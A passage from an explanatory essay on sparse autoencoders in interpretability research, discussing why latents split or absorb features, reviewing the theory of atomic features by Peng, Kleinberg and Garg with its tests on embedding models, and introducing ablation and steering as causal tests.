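A second condition concerns what the dictionary leaves out, and it affects small dictionaries as well. If an optimal dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for "labrador", the direction of "dog" must tilt towards "labrador", even if the network represents the two at right angles. A broad latent's direction can therefore differ from the network's direction for the broad feature, just as GPT-2's single weekday latent was close to an average of the directions for the days.

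Dorrell's results assume an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, in which each input gets the coefficients that minimise the loss. A real encoder has to compute the coefficients in one step and may not find the best ones. The proof doesn't cover the Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied, which have a different penalty, although they do show the absorption it would predict. Dorrell's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them without being optimal.

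To see whether real SAEs come close, Dorrell tested one with an L1 penalty, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. None of the 14 million pairs among its 3,700 most suitable latents broke the condition, and neither did sampled sets of up to 100 latents. The test can detect violations, since they appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, or to French text, German text or computer code. They became more common as the layer got further from layer 8.

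Most of these violations were hierarchies. For example, one latent is rarely active in English, where it apparently responds to French loan words. It was active throughout French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for "as" and "like" was active. So whether two latents form a hierarchy depends on the text, and the choice of training text helps determine which latents the SAE splits.

### A latent for every ray

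If hierarchies cause splitting, splitting might stop once the SAE has turned every hierarchy into separate categories. Dorrell shows that with an L1 penalty it goes much further. Suppose that an optimal SAE rebuilds an activation from its offset $\mathbf{b}$ and two latents with different directions:

$$\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2$$

The penalty is $\lambda(f_1 + f_2)$. A single latent pointing from $\mathbf{b}$ to $\mathbf{x}$ would need only the coefficient $\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}\|$, which is smaller than $f_1 + f_2$ because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. If there are enough latents, giving this activation its own latent in place of the pair therefore lowers the loss. Activations can share a latent without extra loss only if they lie on the same *ray*, a straight line that starts at $\mathbf{b}$ and runs in one direction.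 The best dictionary therefore has one latent for every ray that contains data, except rays whose activations are all so close to $\mathbf{b}$ that they need no latent.

This explains a result that Dorrell cites from earlier work on Gemma 2. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents with opposite decoder directions, each active on 10 to 50% of tokens. A quantity that varies along a line in both directions from $\mathbf{b}$ lies on two rays, so the SAE gives it two latents. When they used an SAE that allows negative coefficients, the pairs disappeared. The activations had not changed, so the rule against negative coefficients must have produced the pairs.

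The nine coloured shapes lie on nine rays, so nine latents give a lower loss than six. In a language model, two passages seldom produce activations on exactly the same ray, so the loss is lowest with close to one latent per input. Gao's observation that an unlimited SAE could give every data point its own latent thus describes the best solution to the training problem. This counts against the conjecture that a large enough SAE finds the true features, because with this loss the number of distinct activations in the data determines where splitting stops.

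Real dictionaries are far from this limit because they have far fewer latents than their training data has activations. One commenter on Till's post agreed that the limiting case discards all the structure in the data, but thought the objective might still do something reasonable at practical sizes. The commenter added that it is better for an SAE to split features into too many pieces than to mix them together, because people can still trace circuits through the pieces. This is a reason to use SAEs as tools, but it is no reason to think that the pieces at any particular size are features the network itself uses.

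### Features that need several dimensions

Some features may need more than the single direction assumed in these arguments. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) plot activations from the language model Mistral-7B for the names of days and months, and find that they form rings. Moving an activation around its ring changes which day or month the model predicts, so the model seems to use the position on the ring. If so, the feature is a plane in which the activations form a circle, and neither a single "weekday" latent nor seven latents for the separate days match it. The weekday latent in GPT-2 may have split into seven because the feature is circular and an SAE can only describe it in pieces.

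If only one latent may be active at a time, the SAE can rebuild only the points along each latent's direction, so it needs many latents spaced around the circle. Keeping the error below a tenth of the radius requires 32 latents, and keeping it below a hundredth requires 315. If two may be active at once, three latents with directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. Let a feature have *d* dimensions, let its activations have length *t*, and let at most *k* latents be active, with *k* smaller than *d*. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ on every input, the number of latents *N* must satisfy

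$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where *C* does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so the minimum doubles each time the permitted error halves. For a three-dimensional feature with one active latent, it quadruples. No finite number of latents can bring the error to zero. Splitting is unavoidable under these conditions, whatever method the analyst uses to train the SAE.

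However, the proof only applies if the activations fill at least a small continuous region of the feature's space. If they formed seven tight clusters on a ring, seven latents would be enough, and splitting could stop there. SAEs also usually allow dozens of active latents per input, so the bound does not force a circle to split. It matters more for features with many dimensions, and when other features on the same token use up some of the allowed active latents.

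Dalili and Mahdavi showed the effect on artificial data. They trained TopK SAEs on features of known dimension and counted how many latents accounted for 90% of each feature's reconstruction. When they cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count for 16-dimensional features rose from about 32 to about 647, while the count for four-dimensional features stayed near 8. Reconstruction also got worse, so some of the extra latents may reflect a poor fit.

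An L1 penalty favours splitting even when *k* is large enough. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if an SAE already has two latents at right angles that span the plane of a circle, adding a third direction between them lowers the loss, provided the penalty is not too strong. For a point halfway between the first two, the L1 norm of the activations is about 1.41 times the radius when both are active, but only equal to the radius when the point has its own latent. The same reasoning as in Dorrell's triangle applies to every point on the circle that does not yet have a latent.

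### How much redesigned SAEs help

If the objective causes splitting and absorption, changing the objective should reduce them. In a Matryoshka SAE, a small part of the dictionary has to reconstruct activations on its own. That part has no room for a latent for every word, so its "starts with S" latent has to be active on "short", because no other latent there can represent the S. OrtSAE instead discourages latents from having similar decoder directions. Till had proposed this in 2024, and a commenter who tried it on a small model found only a slight loss of accuracy.

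Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For a pair of latents with similar directions, it squares each latent's coefficients, sums them over the batch and takes the square root, then adds the two results. Suppose a batch has 20 inputs with only the parent and 5 with both parent and child, each at strength 1. The pair term is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$ after absorption, so absorption increases this penalty. The L1 total, by contrast, falls from 30 to about 27.1 with absorption. A weight reduces the C²R penalty for pairs whose directions are less similar, so that unrelated latents do not merge.

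In this example, the advantage of separate latents disappears if the parent occurs with the child more often than without it. Jin and colleagues' guarantee against absorption also depends on a condition, which held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

They compared the designs on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents and averaging over five training runs for each design. The baseline was Batch TopK, a form of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

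| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Average similarity to the nearest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.10 |

All three redesigns reduced absorption by more than half, and Matryoshka reduced it by about four fifths. They lost little accuracy. On a measure of how well reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, Matryoshka scored 0.960, and the others scored between 0.962 and 0.963.

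The number of latents per first letter, which is meant to measure splitting, changed by less than the margin of error. On the larger model Qwen3-8B, it was identical for all four designs. But this number was already close to 1 for the baseline, and it could not detect a "dog" latent splitting into breeds. So it is still unclear how much these designs reduce splitting in general.

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) instead uses groups of six latents that switch on together as its basic unit, and limits the number of active groups. One group can then represent a whole ring of months, since representing different positions on the ring doesn't require activating more groups. On GPT-2 Small, absorption left the first-letter latents completely inactive in 8.7% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary design. In a similar test of ten families of concepts, such as weekdays,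 countries and colours, average absorption was 23.9%, compared with 46.4%. A group that detected a family also identified which member was present 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE.

SASA reconstructs the layer's output less accurately than Batch TopK. Setting that output to zero raises the model's prediction loss. SASA's reconstruction removed 98.7% of that increase and Batch TopK's removed 99.7%, so SASA left about four times as much. Its groups were also somewhat harder to describe in words.

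Matryoshka's large advantage on Gemma 2 2B did not appear in Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2, where Batch TopK had the lowest first-letter absorption of the ordinary designs. The two studies used different models and training settings, and neither result is enough to rank the designs.

Redesigned SAEs also have biases of their own. Matryoshka favours broad latents because the analyst requires part of the dictionary to be short, and OrtSAE and C²R favour dissimilar directions because they penalise similar ones. The low similarity between latents in the table is therefore partly what Jin and colleagues trained for, and they acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar. SASA requires the analyst to choose a group size, and cutting it from six to two raised absorption in concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%. One group of six was active on days, months,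 years and seasons, so it is unclear whether it should count as one feature or four.

### What a missing or narrow latent is worth as evidence

These results support the reply that SAEs can cause splitting by themselves. Suppose a "dog" latent in a small dictionary is replaced by latents for breeds in a larger one. An SAE with an L1 penalty would tend to make this replacement even if the network had a general dog feature and used it constantly, because the penalty is larger when a dog latent and a breed latent are both active than when a breed latent alone represents the same input. Splitting is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks broad features, since it is likely whether or not the network has them.

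If the dictionary has enough room, an L1 penalty also rewards a latent for a single breed, such as "labrador", whenever activations for that breed lie close to their own ray. This could happen because the network has a separate feature for labradors, because it combines several more general features, or because it represents breeds as positions in a space of several dimensions. A narrow latent is therefore weak evidence that the network has the narrow feature. A realist who attributes the loss of "dog" to the SAE needs evidence beyond the latent itself to count "labrador" as a real feature.

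A latent is better evidence about the network's features when the training objective discourages it. If a broad latent remained active on all its cases in a large dictionary, or came back in a still larger one, the L1 penalty could not explain it. Evidence from outside the SAE's loss can also help. In the first-letter experiment, the probe found a direction for "starts with S" without relying on the SAE, and removing that direction from latent 1085 removed the latent's effect on spelling. This is good evidence that the network has and uses the broad feature, even on a word where the broad latent is inactive. Because the rest of latent 1085 had almost no effect on the task, the experiment doesn't support a separate "short" feature.

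## A theory of atomic features and its tests

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report that some broad latents disappear as the dictionary grows and return when it grows further. They offer a realist theory that predicts this, in which a model builds its activations from a fixed list of atomic features, or *atoms*. Small SAEs learn the most common atoms, and larger SAEs learn more of them. Dictionaries of different sizes would then be partial copies of one list, and the structure of the network would make that list the correct one.

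### One postulate

The theory rests on a single postulate. There is a list of *M* directions such that every activation is a sum of at most *K* of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for input *x*, $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the direction of atom *i*, and $z_i(x)$ is its strength, which is never negative and is zero for all but at most *K* atoms. This is the linear representation hypothesis with two additions. The limit *K* makes sparsity a fact about the network as well as a setting of the SAE. The directions must also differ enough that the activation determines the strengths. Formally, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, every list of coefficients $\mathbf{v}$ with at most 2*K* nonzero entries must satisfy

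$$\|\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}\| \geq \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|$$

where $\mathbf{A}$ contains the directions of all the atoms. The number is 2*K* because two codes with *K* active atoms each can differ in at most 2*K* places. If no such difference adds up to zero, two different codes cannot produce the same activation.

The nine coloured shapes fail this condition if two shapes can appear together, because different pairs can then add up to the same activation. The six directions for colours and shapes meet it because they are at right angles to each other.

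### What a rival list would cost

Peng and colleagues prove that the atomic list is unique among efficient dictionaries, provided that the activations are varied enough. Every group of *K* atoms must occur together on some inputs, in so many different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces contains them all. They call this *richness*. Given richness, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than *K* active latents. A rival with fewer than *M* directions must use at least 2*K* latents on some inputs. (The theorem doesn't cover a rival that is at least as long as the atomic list and also less sparse.)

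The proof assumes that a rival always needs fewer than 2*K* latents. The rival has only finitely many groups of latents, so by richness one group must cover every mixture of a given *K* atoms. Any *K* atoms together therefore use fewer than 2*K* of the rival's directions. But because the atoms are independent, any group of up to 2*K* atoms must use at least as many directions as it has atoms. A combinatorial argument then pairs each atom with its own rival direction, so the rival list cannot be shorter than the list of atoms.

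For most arrangements of atoms, a shorter list costs far more than a doubling. Peng and colleagues also show that for almost every choice of *M* directions in *n* dimensions, a rival with *M′* directions must sometimes use at least

$$1 + (n-1)\,\frac{M - M'}{M}$$

latents. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a list that is shorter by a tenth would need at least 309 active latents on some inputs. They published computer-checked versions of their proofs, so doubts about the theory should focus on its assumptions.

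In this theory, an "atomic" feature can be a combination of simpler concepts, such as "blue square" in the original coloured-shapes example. Every input there shows one shape in one colour, always at full strength. The nine coloured shapes satisfy the postulate with *K* = 1, and they are rich because, at *K* = 1, each atom only has to occur. The six colour and shape directions form a shorter list but need two active latents, exactly the doubling that the theorem requires. The theory therefore counts the nine coloured shapes as the atoms. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, and any two of the six could occur together, one latent per coloured shape would no longer fit and the six would be the atoms. Whether a feature is atomic therefore depends on how the activations vary.

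Bushnaq's hypothetical model, which represents a thousand animals and fifty attributes, raises a similar problem. If each input mentions one animal, the animal directions can describe each activation with a single atom, while the smaller set of attribute directions needs up to fifty. The animals are therefore the atoms under this theory, but some of the model's circuits use the attributes. So a network can use features that are not in its sparsest description, even when that description is unique.

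### Which atoms a small SAE finds

Nobody knows *M* for a real model, and it may be far larger than any dictionary. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a *recovery principle* for SAEs with fewer latents than there are atoms. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and let $p_{(j)}$ be the prevalence of the *j*-th most common atom. The total prevalence of the atoms beyond the *m* most common is

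$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

An SAE with *m* latents recovers atom *i* if

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where the constant *C* does not depend on *m* or *M*. Recovery means that one latent has nearly the atom's direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. The principle applies to SAEs that allow *K* active latents and have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The training data must also be well behaved. No atom may always accompany another, and the strengths of the active atoms must vary over the whole range of combinations.

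An SAE that kept the *m* most common atoms would have an error of at most $K\,T(m)$, so a good SAE has a low error if the remaining atoms are rare. A common atom such as "blue" then occurs in many combinations that the SAE reconstructs well. One group of latents must cover mixtures of "blue" and "square", and another must cover mixtures of "blue" and "circle". The two kinds of mixture have only "blue" in common, so the two groups must share a latent that points along "blue".

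Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing words for a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent one word for both. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need to add a word for "no sidewalk". Separate words for tree and sidewalk therefore work just as well and are useful more often.

To see how much the principle guarantees, suppose that prevalence falls as the inverse square of rank, so that $p_{(r)} = c/r^2$. The sum of $1/j^2$ over all *j* above *m* is about $1/m$, so $T(m)$ is about $c/m$. The atom of rank *r* then meets the condition if

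$$\frac{c}{r^2} \geq \frac{C\,c}{m}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r \leq \sqrt{\frac{m}{C}}$$

An SAE four times as large is guaranteed to find only twice as many atoms. An SAE with 4,096 latents is guaranteed to find $64/\sqrt{C}$ atoms, whereas almost 3,000 latents persisted in the experiments with an SAE of that size. In the published proof, *C* grows very quickly with *K* and exceeds $10^{77}$ for *K* = 32, so in this case the proof does not guarantee that the SAE will find any atoms.

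Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak, and in simulations their SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms. The principle gives a reason to expect common atoms to appear first and persist, but it doesn't predict how many will. A persistence rate of 30% would have been as consistent with it as one of 70%.

### Latents that persist

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that related texts have similar vectors. The models were Google's Gemini Embedding 2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with 4,096. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors for about 90 million texts, doubling the dictionary size each time from 512 latents up to 131,072. They set the number of active latents to 32 for SAEs of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for the next three sizes and 128 for the two largest.

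The theory's first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE should have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the results for three of the smaller SAEs and two controls. In one control, they retrained the smaller SAE with 128 active latents. In the other, they compared two Gemini SAEs of the same size trained from different seeds.

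| Latents in the smaller SAE | Matched in every larger SAE (Gemini, Nemotron) | The same, with 128 active in the smaller SAE | Matched in an SAE of equal size (Gemini only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2%, 50.6% | 43.2%, 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6%, 69.4% | 58.7%, 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5%, 38.9% | 39.3%, 41.5% | 54.5% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise a figure of about 70%, which is the highest for the three sizes. Still, most latents in the 4,096-latent SAE had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The seed control makes the lower figure for 32,768 latents weaker evidence against atomic features. In the Gemini SAE of that size, 51.5% of latents lacked a match in at least one of the two larger SAEs, but 45.5% lacked one even in an SAE of equal size trained from a different seed. Most of the instability at this size therefore occurs without any change in dictionary size.

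With a threshold of 0.7, "blue" could count as persistent even if it has split into coloured shapes. But Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation between their activations, again with a threshold of 0.7. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common, the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is 0.5, so they would not count as a match. By this measure, 59.7% of the 4,096 Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron ones persisted. Splits miscounted as matches are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

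Common latents were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92% of the time. The relation was weaker in the smallest SAEs. Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. In k-means clustering, by contrast, which assigns each text to exactly one group, all the groups became narrower as their number grew. These results are evidence against the idea that a larger dictionary just makes every latent narrower, although Peng and colleagues note that an SAE's size and sparsity settings partly determine how common its latents can be.

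### Latents shared across training texts

The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that occur often in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text and compared every pair of collections. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched, and the median was 1%.

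The collections were less independent than this may suggest. One contained all the training texts, and the other four came from two ways of dividing most of the same datasets in half. Only two of the ten pairs had no dataset in common. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate components with similar variance. Even so, the lowest figure of 26% represents over 4,000 latents, too many to match by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. Latents that were common in both collections were again the most likely to match.

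Peng and colleagues speculate that different networks may share atoms too. Directions in two models are not comparable, so the team matched latents by their activations. They found about 11,000 matches between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, or 8% of each dictionary. Examples include latents for trade tariffs and for comments in source code. Both SAEs processed the same texts, so the matches may partly reflect those texts.

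### Parents that return, and molecules

The third prediction is that large enough SAEs will have latents for both a parent feature, such as "dog", and its children, such as "labrador". It comes from a version of the recovery principle that Peng and colleagues prove for families with one parent and two children.

They tested this on the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of about 69,000 cities, and the classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, they chose the single latent that best identified its members in half of the data and scored it on the other half. This score, F1, is high only if the latent is active on most members and few non-members. At every level of the three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

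In a few cases a parent disappeared as the SAE grew, then came back. The 512-latent Gemini SAE has a latent for words that start with *a*, and it is active on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups: *ab*, *ah*, *ap* and *as*. With 2,048 latents, the best "starts with *a*" latent is active on only 24% of the *ab* words, 34% of the *ap* words and 39% of the *as* words, and these groups have latents of their own. With 131,072 latents, a broad latent is active on at least 93% of each group, and each group also has a narrow latent. Some other letters show the same dip.

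Peng and colleagues explain the dip by treating some latents as *molecules*, which are mixtures of atoms. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one latent for this family learns a direction close to "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in, and uses it for every pet. An SAE with two latents learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With three latents, it can learn the atoms separately, and the parent latent, "pet", returns.

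Whether the third latent is useful depends on how the strengths vary. Suppose "pet" and "dog" have directions at right angles and strengths *s* and *t*. A molecule latent pointing halfway between them leaves a squared error of $(s-t)^2/2$. If *s* and *t* vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average error is 1/12, while the activation's average squared length is 2/3. The molecule therefore misses 12.5% of the squared length, which separate latents would recover by using one more active latent. But if *s* always equals *t*, the molecule reconstructs the activation exactly, so the third latent adds nothing and the family can stay split at every size. Peng and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that parent and child strengths vary over a full range of combinations.

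The molecule account also covers latents that mix loosely related meanings. A latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues could describe it as a sum of latents from the largest SAE, which has separate latents for the films and the electrical devices. Narrow latents that share a parent should point in similar directions while they are molecules, but not once they are atoms. Among latents for words that start with *a* followed by a particular second letter, the median similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

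This agrees with Leask and colleagues' finding that they could partly break narrow latents into components resembling broad ones. But Leask and colleagues doubted that larger SAEs would reach a final set of units, while Peng and colleagues expect the mixtures to separate.

### Size or sparsity?

The two largest SAEs in the main series, where recovery was best, were also the only ones with 128 active latents. When Peng and colleagues trained smaller SAEs with 128 active latents, the dip in the parent's score disappeared. They retrained only the SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, so they would have missed a dip that occurred only at sizes in between. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

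The parent's return is therefore weaker evidence about dictionary size than it first appears. It fits the molecule account, since a molecule saves an active latent, which matters less when more latents can be active. It also fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption falls as L0 rises.

The argument against realism then applies to the number of active latents instead, which the analyst chooses just as freely as the dictionary size. Peng and colleagues can answer that *K* is a property of the network, so one setting is right and the others distort the results. That answer requires a way to find *K* without already knowing the atoms. They cite a proposal by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to choose the sparsity at which the learned directions are closest to orthogonal, but the atoms need not be orthogonal.

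The persistence results do not identify *K* either. The recovery principle assumes the same *K* at every size, but the main experiment used three different values. Giving the smaller SAE 128 active latents reduced persistence in five of the six comparisons in the table. This test also failed to hold *K* constant, because the larger SAEs kept their original settings and some had only 64 active latents.

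### What the experiments leave open

Persistent latents support the postulate only to the extent that other explanations predict fewer of them. SAEs trained with the same objective on the same texts could share latents because the texts have a stable sparse structure, which even a random network partly preserves. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because few latents recurred when other researchers trained SAEs on a random GPT-2. The same control on a random embedding model would show how much of the 70% depends on what these models have learned.

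Peng and colleagues describe text-generating models as a natural next step. An embedding is a model's final output, which other software compares with other embeddings, so the results provide little evidence about whether features play a part in a network's internal computation. In a text generator, later layers compute with an activation, so researchers can test which directions those layers use. Evidence from text generators has also been less favourable to the theory. For Gemma 2 models, absorption was worse in larger dictionaries, up to about 1 million latents. Peng and colleagues would expect absorption to lessen in larger dictionaries if the analyst allowed enough active latents, and they suggest that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were too sparse. Nobody has tested this on Claude in the way they tested the embedding models.

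The molecule experiments use the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms. Each of these latents is one atom by definition, so the decompositions cannot show that "starts with *a*" is atomic. An SAE with a million latents might split it again. Agreement between seeds fell from 87% at 4,096 latents to about 55% at 32,768, and if it keeps falling, many of the stand-ins would change with the seed. The recall figures for the *a* words are stronger evidence than the decompositions because they do not depend on the choice of stand-ins.

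For hierarchies, the theory also gives up the uniqueness of the directions. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, then for any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$z_{\text{dog}}\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{lab}}\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{lab}} = (z_{\text{dog}} + \lambda z_{\text{lab}})\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{lab}}\,(\mathbf{a}_{\text{lab}} - \lambda\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{dog}})$$

Both sides give the same activation with the same number of active latents, and each latent is active on the same inputs. But if the original directions are at right angles and $\lambda = 1$, the new "labrador" direction is 45 degrees from the old one. Two SAEs could therefore have "labrador" latents that are active on exactly the same texts but have different directions. Hierarchies, where splitting is most common, also violate the richness condition because "labrador" never occurs without "dog", so the uniqueness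 theorem does not apply to them.

A negative $\lambda$ would produce absorption, because it moves part of "dog" into the "labrador" latent. It would also reduce the coefficient of "dog", which cannot fall below zero. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be much stronger than the parent on some inputs, so no fixed negative $\lambda$ works on all of them. In Chanin and colleagues' derivation, the parent and child always have the same strength, and absorption does not reduce accuracy. Which assumption holds for a given pair of features depends on the network's activations and may differ between letters, animals and cities.

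### Other theorems about uniqueness

Nelson and colleagues also prove a uniqueness result, under different conditions. They compare two trained SAEs with each other and don't assume a true list of features. The two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and the same codes if four conditions hold: both reconstruct the data accurately, no two latents always occur together, the strengths of active latents vary freely over some range, and the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly independent. This result is weaker than the one Peng and colleagues claim because it shows only that the SAEs agree, but an analyst can check the independence condition on a trained SAE.

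In practice, meeting that condition more closely does not always increase agreement between runs. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues' penalty on similar directions reduced the measured departure from independence (from 0.183 to 0.114), but it also reduced the overlap in active latents between two runs (from 0.63 to 0.53). When a slower search algorithm chose the latents instead of the encoder, the penalty increased the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47, so the encoder is part of the problem.

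Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more pessimistic result about ordinary encoders. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions, so they largely cancel and leave 0.2. An SAE with the correct directions then gives the three features coefficients of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which understates the strongest feature and misses the third. Cui and colleagues prove exact and unique recovery only in the limit where features are so rare that almost no input contains more than one. Peng and colleagues' postulate excludes this example, because two opposite directions can add up to zero, and their theorems also allow any encoder, including ones far more powerful than a real SAE's.

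The recovery principle assumes an SAE with nearly optimal error, but leaves open whether training will find one. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that adjusts each latent's offset to control how often it is active. They prove that the method recovers every feature when the data are sparse, non-negative sums of features from a fixed list. The proof assumes that the data have this form, so it cannot show that a language model's activations do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

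### Where the theory conflicts with unlimited splitting

Dorrell showed that an SAE with an L1 penalty and enough latents does best by splitting features until every ray of data has its own latent. Peng and colleagues expect splitting to end in stable atoms. The two results are mathematically compatible because they concern different objectives and different sets of dictionaries.

An L1 penalty favours a single "blue square" latent, but Peng and colleagues only cap the number of active latents, *K*. If *K* is 2, an SAE can use "blue" and "square" together without any extra penalty. Dorrell's limit also applies to dictionaries with at least one latent for every ray, while the recovery principle applies to dictionaries with fewer latents than atoms.

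The requirement that directions differ also removes the one-latent-per-input solution from the start. Two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity $\cos\theta$ differ by a vector of squared length $2 - 2\cos\theta$. The condition requires this to be at least $2\gamma^2$, so

$$\cos\theta \leq 1 - \gamma^2$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.5, no two latents may have a similarity above 0.75. A dictionary with one latent per input would contain many near-duplicates, so Peng and colleagues never compare it with the atomic list.

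Ordinary TopK training does not enforce this requirement. Once an SAE has all the atoms and enough active latents, its error is zero, and adding a "blue square" latent cannot reduce it. But the loss doesn't stop the SAE from learning "blue square" and using it in place of "blue" and "square", since the error would be zero either way. So the theory explains why splitting beyond the atoms may not reduce a TopK SAE's error, but it doesn't show that the SAE will stop there.

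The sharpest conflict is over whether an SAE learns separate latents for a parent feature, such as "dog", and its child, such as "labrador". Dorrell's condition implies that, with an L1 penalty, an optimal SAE of any size will not keep separate directions for the two if the child is active only when the parent is. Peng and colleagues predict that large SAEs with the right sparsity will have latents for both. They found 114,762 parent–child pairs in the largest Gemini SAE, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. These pairs do not refute Dorrell, because the SAE had no L1 penalty and the criterion for a pair was loose. A parent could be inactive in more than a quarter of its child's cases and still count, so some pairs may involve partial absorption.

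A direct test would train L1 and TopK SAEs on the same activations, keep sparsity fixed as the dictionary grows, and follow one parent feature, such as "starts with *a*", across all sizes. If Dorrell's analysis carries over to real encoders, the parent should stay split or absorbed in large L1 dictionaries. If Peng and colleagues are right, it should activate on all its cases in large TopK dictionaries that allow enough active latents. If both happen, unlimited splitting would result from the L1 penalty, and the latents found with that penalty would be a poor guide to how many features a network has.

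## Whether interventions can tell broad features from narrow ones

Researchers can change an activation inside a text generator and see what happens to the output, because the activation feeds later layers, unlike the embeddings that Peng and colleagues studied. Changing a feature for base64 text should affect the output if the network uses that feature, and changing a narrower feature for digits in base64 should have its own effect if the network uses that one too.

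### Ablation and steering

To *ablate* a latent, researchers set its coefficient to zero and leave the rest of the activation alone. If latent *i* has coefficient $f_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the activation $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

To *steer* with a latent, they add its decoder direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ that they choose:

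$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The model then continues its computation from $\mathbf{x}'$. Ablation tests whether the model needed the latent's contribution on that input, while steering tests whether adding the direction is enough to produce an effect.

Both methods rely on an interventionist idea of cause, whose best-known defender is the philosopher James Woodward. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) explains that Woodward treats causes and effects as variables, and that an ideal intervention works like a switch that sets one of them. A barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not produce one, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. A latent could likewise predict an output without influencing it.

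Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that successful steering identifies a "control handle", a direction that changes the model's behaviour, but does not establish that the model uses that direction as a variable or that no other direction would work as well. The imaginary network that draws animals would probably draw a giraffe if someone steered it with a "giraffe" latent, even though none of its later layers treats giraffes as a separate kind of animal.

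Most early demonstrations were of this sort. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts how Templeton and colleagues set a "transit infrastructure" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its highest normal value. When asked for the best way to reach a grocery store down the street, the model had originally suggested walking, but now suggested walking across the bridge. Another Anthropic team lowered Claude's score on a test of social bias by raising a latent labelled "neutrality and impartiality", but warned that a latent's label does not reliably predict the direction of its effect. Nobody knew what the right feature would have done in these cases, so the latents' effects could not be compared with it.

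### A task with known variables

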